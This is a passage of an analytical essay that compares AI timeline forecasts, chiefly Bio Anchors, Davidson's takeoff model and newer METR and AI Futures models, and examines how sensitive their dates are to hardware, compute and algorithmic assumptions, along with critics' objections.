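Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox also needed the lower requirement to reach it. Crox calls lowering the requirement the more debatable of the two changes. It rests on a judgement of how much work AI could do in 2024, which the growth figures do not depend on. Alexander's figures of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold also differ from Crox's 2.5-fold and 12-fold, though both pairs show growth several times faster than expected.

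The hardware doubling time made little difference to Crox's result. His scenarios assume that the computing a dollar buys grows 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, which is the slow end of the range he considered plausible. He estimated that the leading systems of 2024 used 10^27 effective FLOP, 17.6 doublings short of the new requirement. At 12-fold growth a year, reaching it takes 4.9 years. If only the hardware doubling time changes, it takes 4.7 years with a doubling time of 1.7 years and 5.2 years with one of 4.1 years, a difference of six months.

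Crox also tested faster growth in chip spending. Davidson's model assumes that world spending on chips grows 19% a year once AI has begun to attract very large investments. Raising that rate to 40% made the date only about four months earlier. At that stage, the size of the largest training run depends more on algorithms and on the share of the world's chips one developer can use than on how fast total chip production grows.

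### Do single values hide the uncertainty?

Bio Anchors uses a probability distribution for the computation required, but single values for each year's hardware price, spending and algorithmic progress. Barnett objected that the final distribution therefore leaves out uncertainty about all three. He thought that correcting this, and a hardware forecast he considered optimistic, would make the distribution wider and later. The model would then hardly narrow his earlier view that advanced AI was 10 to 100 years away. Hobbhahn also criticized the missing uncertainty, but argued for an earlier date.

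They were right about the omission, but it matters less for hardware than it seems. With Cotra's other assumptions, each factor of ten in the training requirement moves the date by about four years, and her distribution covers more than 20 factors of ten. The full range of hardware forecasts moves the date by ten years. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the requirement alone gives a standard deviation of 20 years and hardware alone gives a standard deviation of three years, the total is 20.2 years.

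A commenter replied to Barnett that a wider distribution makes very early dates more likely, as well as later ones. The early dates proved to be the more important omission. Alexander notes that Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. He thinks that using distributions for the inputs might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

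Probability distributions over the doubling time would have helped only if they had been wide enough. Threefold annual progress is a doubling time of 0.63 years, a quarter of the 2.5 years in the middle of Cotra's range. A distribution that allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction would have gone no lower than 1.25 years.

Davidson's model did include this kind of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a run with 10,000 sets of randomly drawn inputs and an analysis of which inputs matter most. Yet the model's central date was also much too late for the growth that followed, because the random draws were centred on a wrong value.

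In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have found in Bio Anchors and doesn't claim that its inputs are precise, but he considers the method useful for setting limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence of using the model to reject the view that AI must be centuries away. It is less convincing for the late limit, because a date near the end of the century depends on hardware getting cheaper for decades.

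### Does the model just restate Moore's law?

Alexander summarises a more basic objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, that Bio Anchors just repackages the assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If computing keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford enough to meet any estimate of what AI requires, even one based on simulating evolution. The biological estimates would then add detail but not much evidence.

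Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting Earth. The model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He also argues that the assumption about hardware did not end up mattering much, because AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down.

The criticism of the model as published was fair. Comparing slower hardware progress to a meteor strike is too generous, because a meteor strike is unlikely, while slower progress was a real possibility in 2020 and had already happened once. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, stopping all price declines in 2025 moves the forecast date from 2050 to 2073, and the date would be later still if algorithmic gains levelled off as Cotra expected.

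With algorithms improving threefold a year, the date moves only from 2034 to 2036 if hardware prices stop falling. Alexander's second reply is correct in that case, but it depends on progress that Cotra did not forecast. If AI takes much longer than people now expect and spending levels off, Nostalgebraist's objection will be strong again.

Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. Alexander thinks this was the real problem, and the growth figures support him.

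### Sensitivity in the newer models

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 can't be used to measure this directly, because it takes total computation as an input and has no separate hardware price. However, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference between the model's median date for superhuman coding and that of its predecessor. It attributes about two years to a smaller speed-up from AI doing AI research, about one year to slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, another to accounting for the computation that experiments need, and the last to various other changes. The year attributed to slower growth is an upper limit on the effect of hardware prices, since it also includes the effects of spending and staff.

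The model is much more sensitive to how it extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. One author's settings put full automation of coding in 2029 if each doubling of task length takes less effort than the last, and in 2034 if every doubling takes the same effort. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the same setting can move the date from 2028 to 2049. This 21-year shift is twice the effect of the whole hardware range in the simplified Bio Anchors.

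Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, built a model that has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use task lengths. It relates effective compute to the share of AI research that AI can do, and its median date for automating 99% of that research is in 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and on how much more effective compute it takes to automate a further share of the work. The other parameters have modest effects.

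But Kwa did not vary the growth of compute, which is 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The sensitivity test therefore can't show that compute is unimportant, especially since more compute in this model both trains larger systems and speeds up research. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress "hits a wall". He says this could happen if, for example, compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly from about 2030 and laboratories find no new way to turn resources into better performance.
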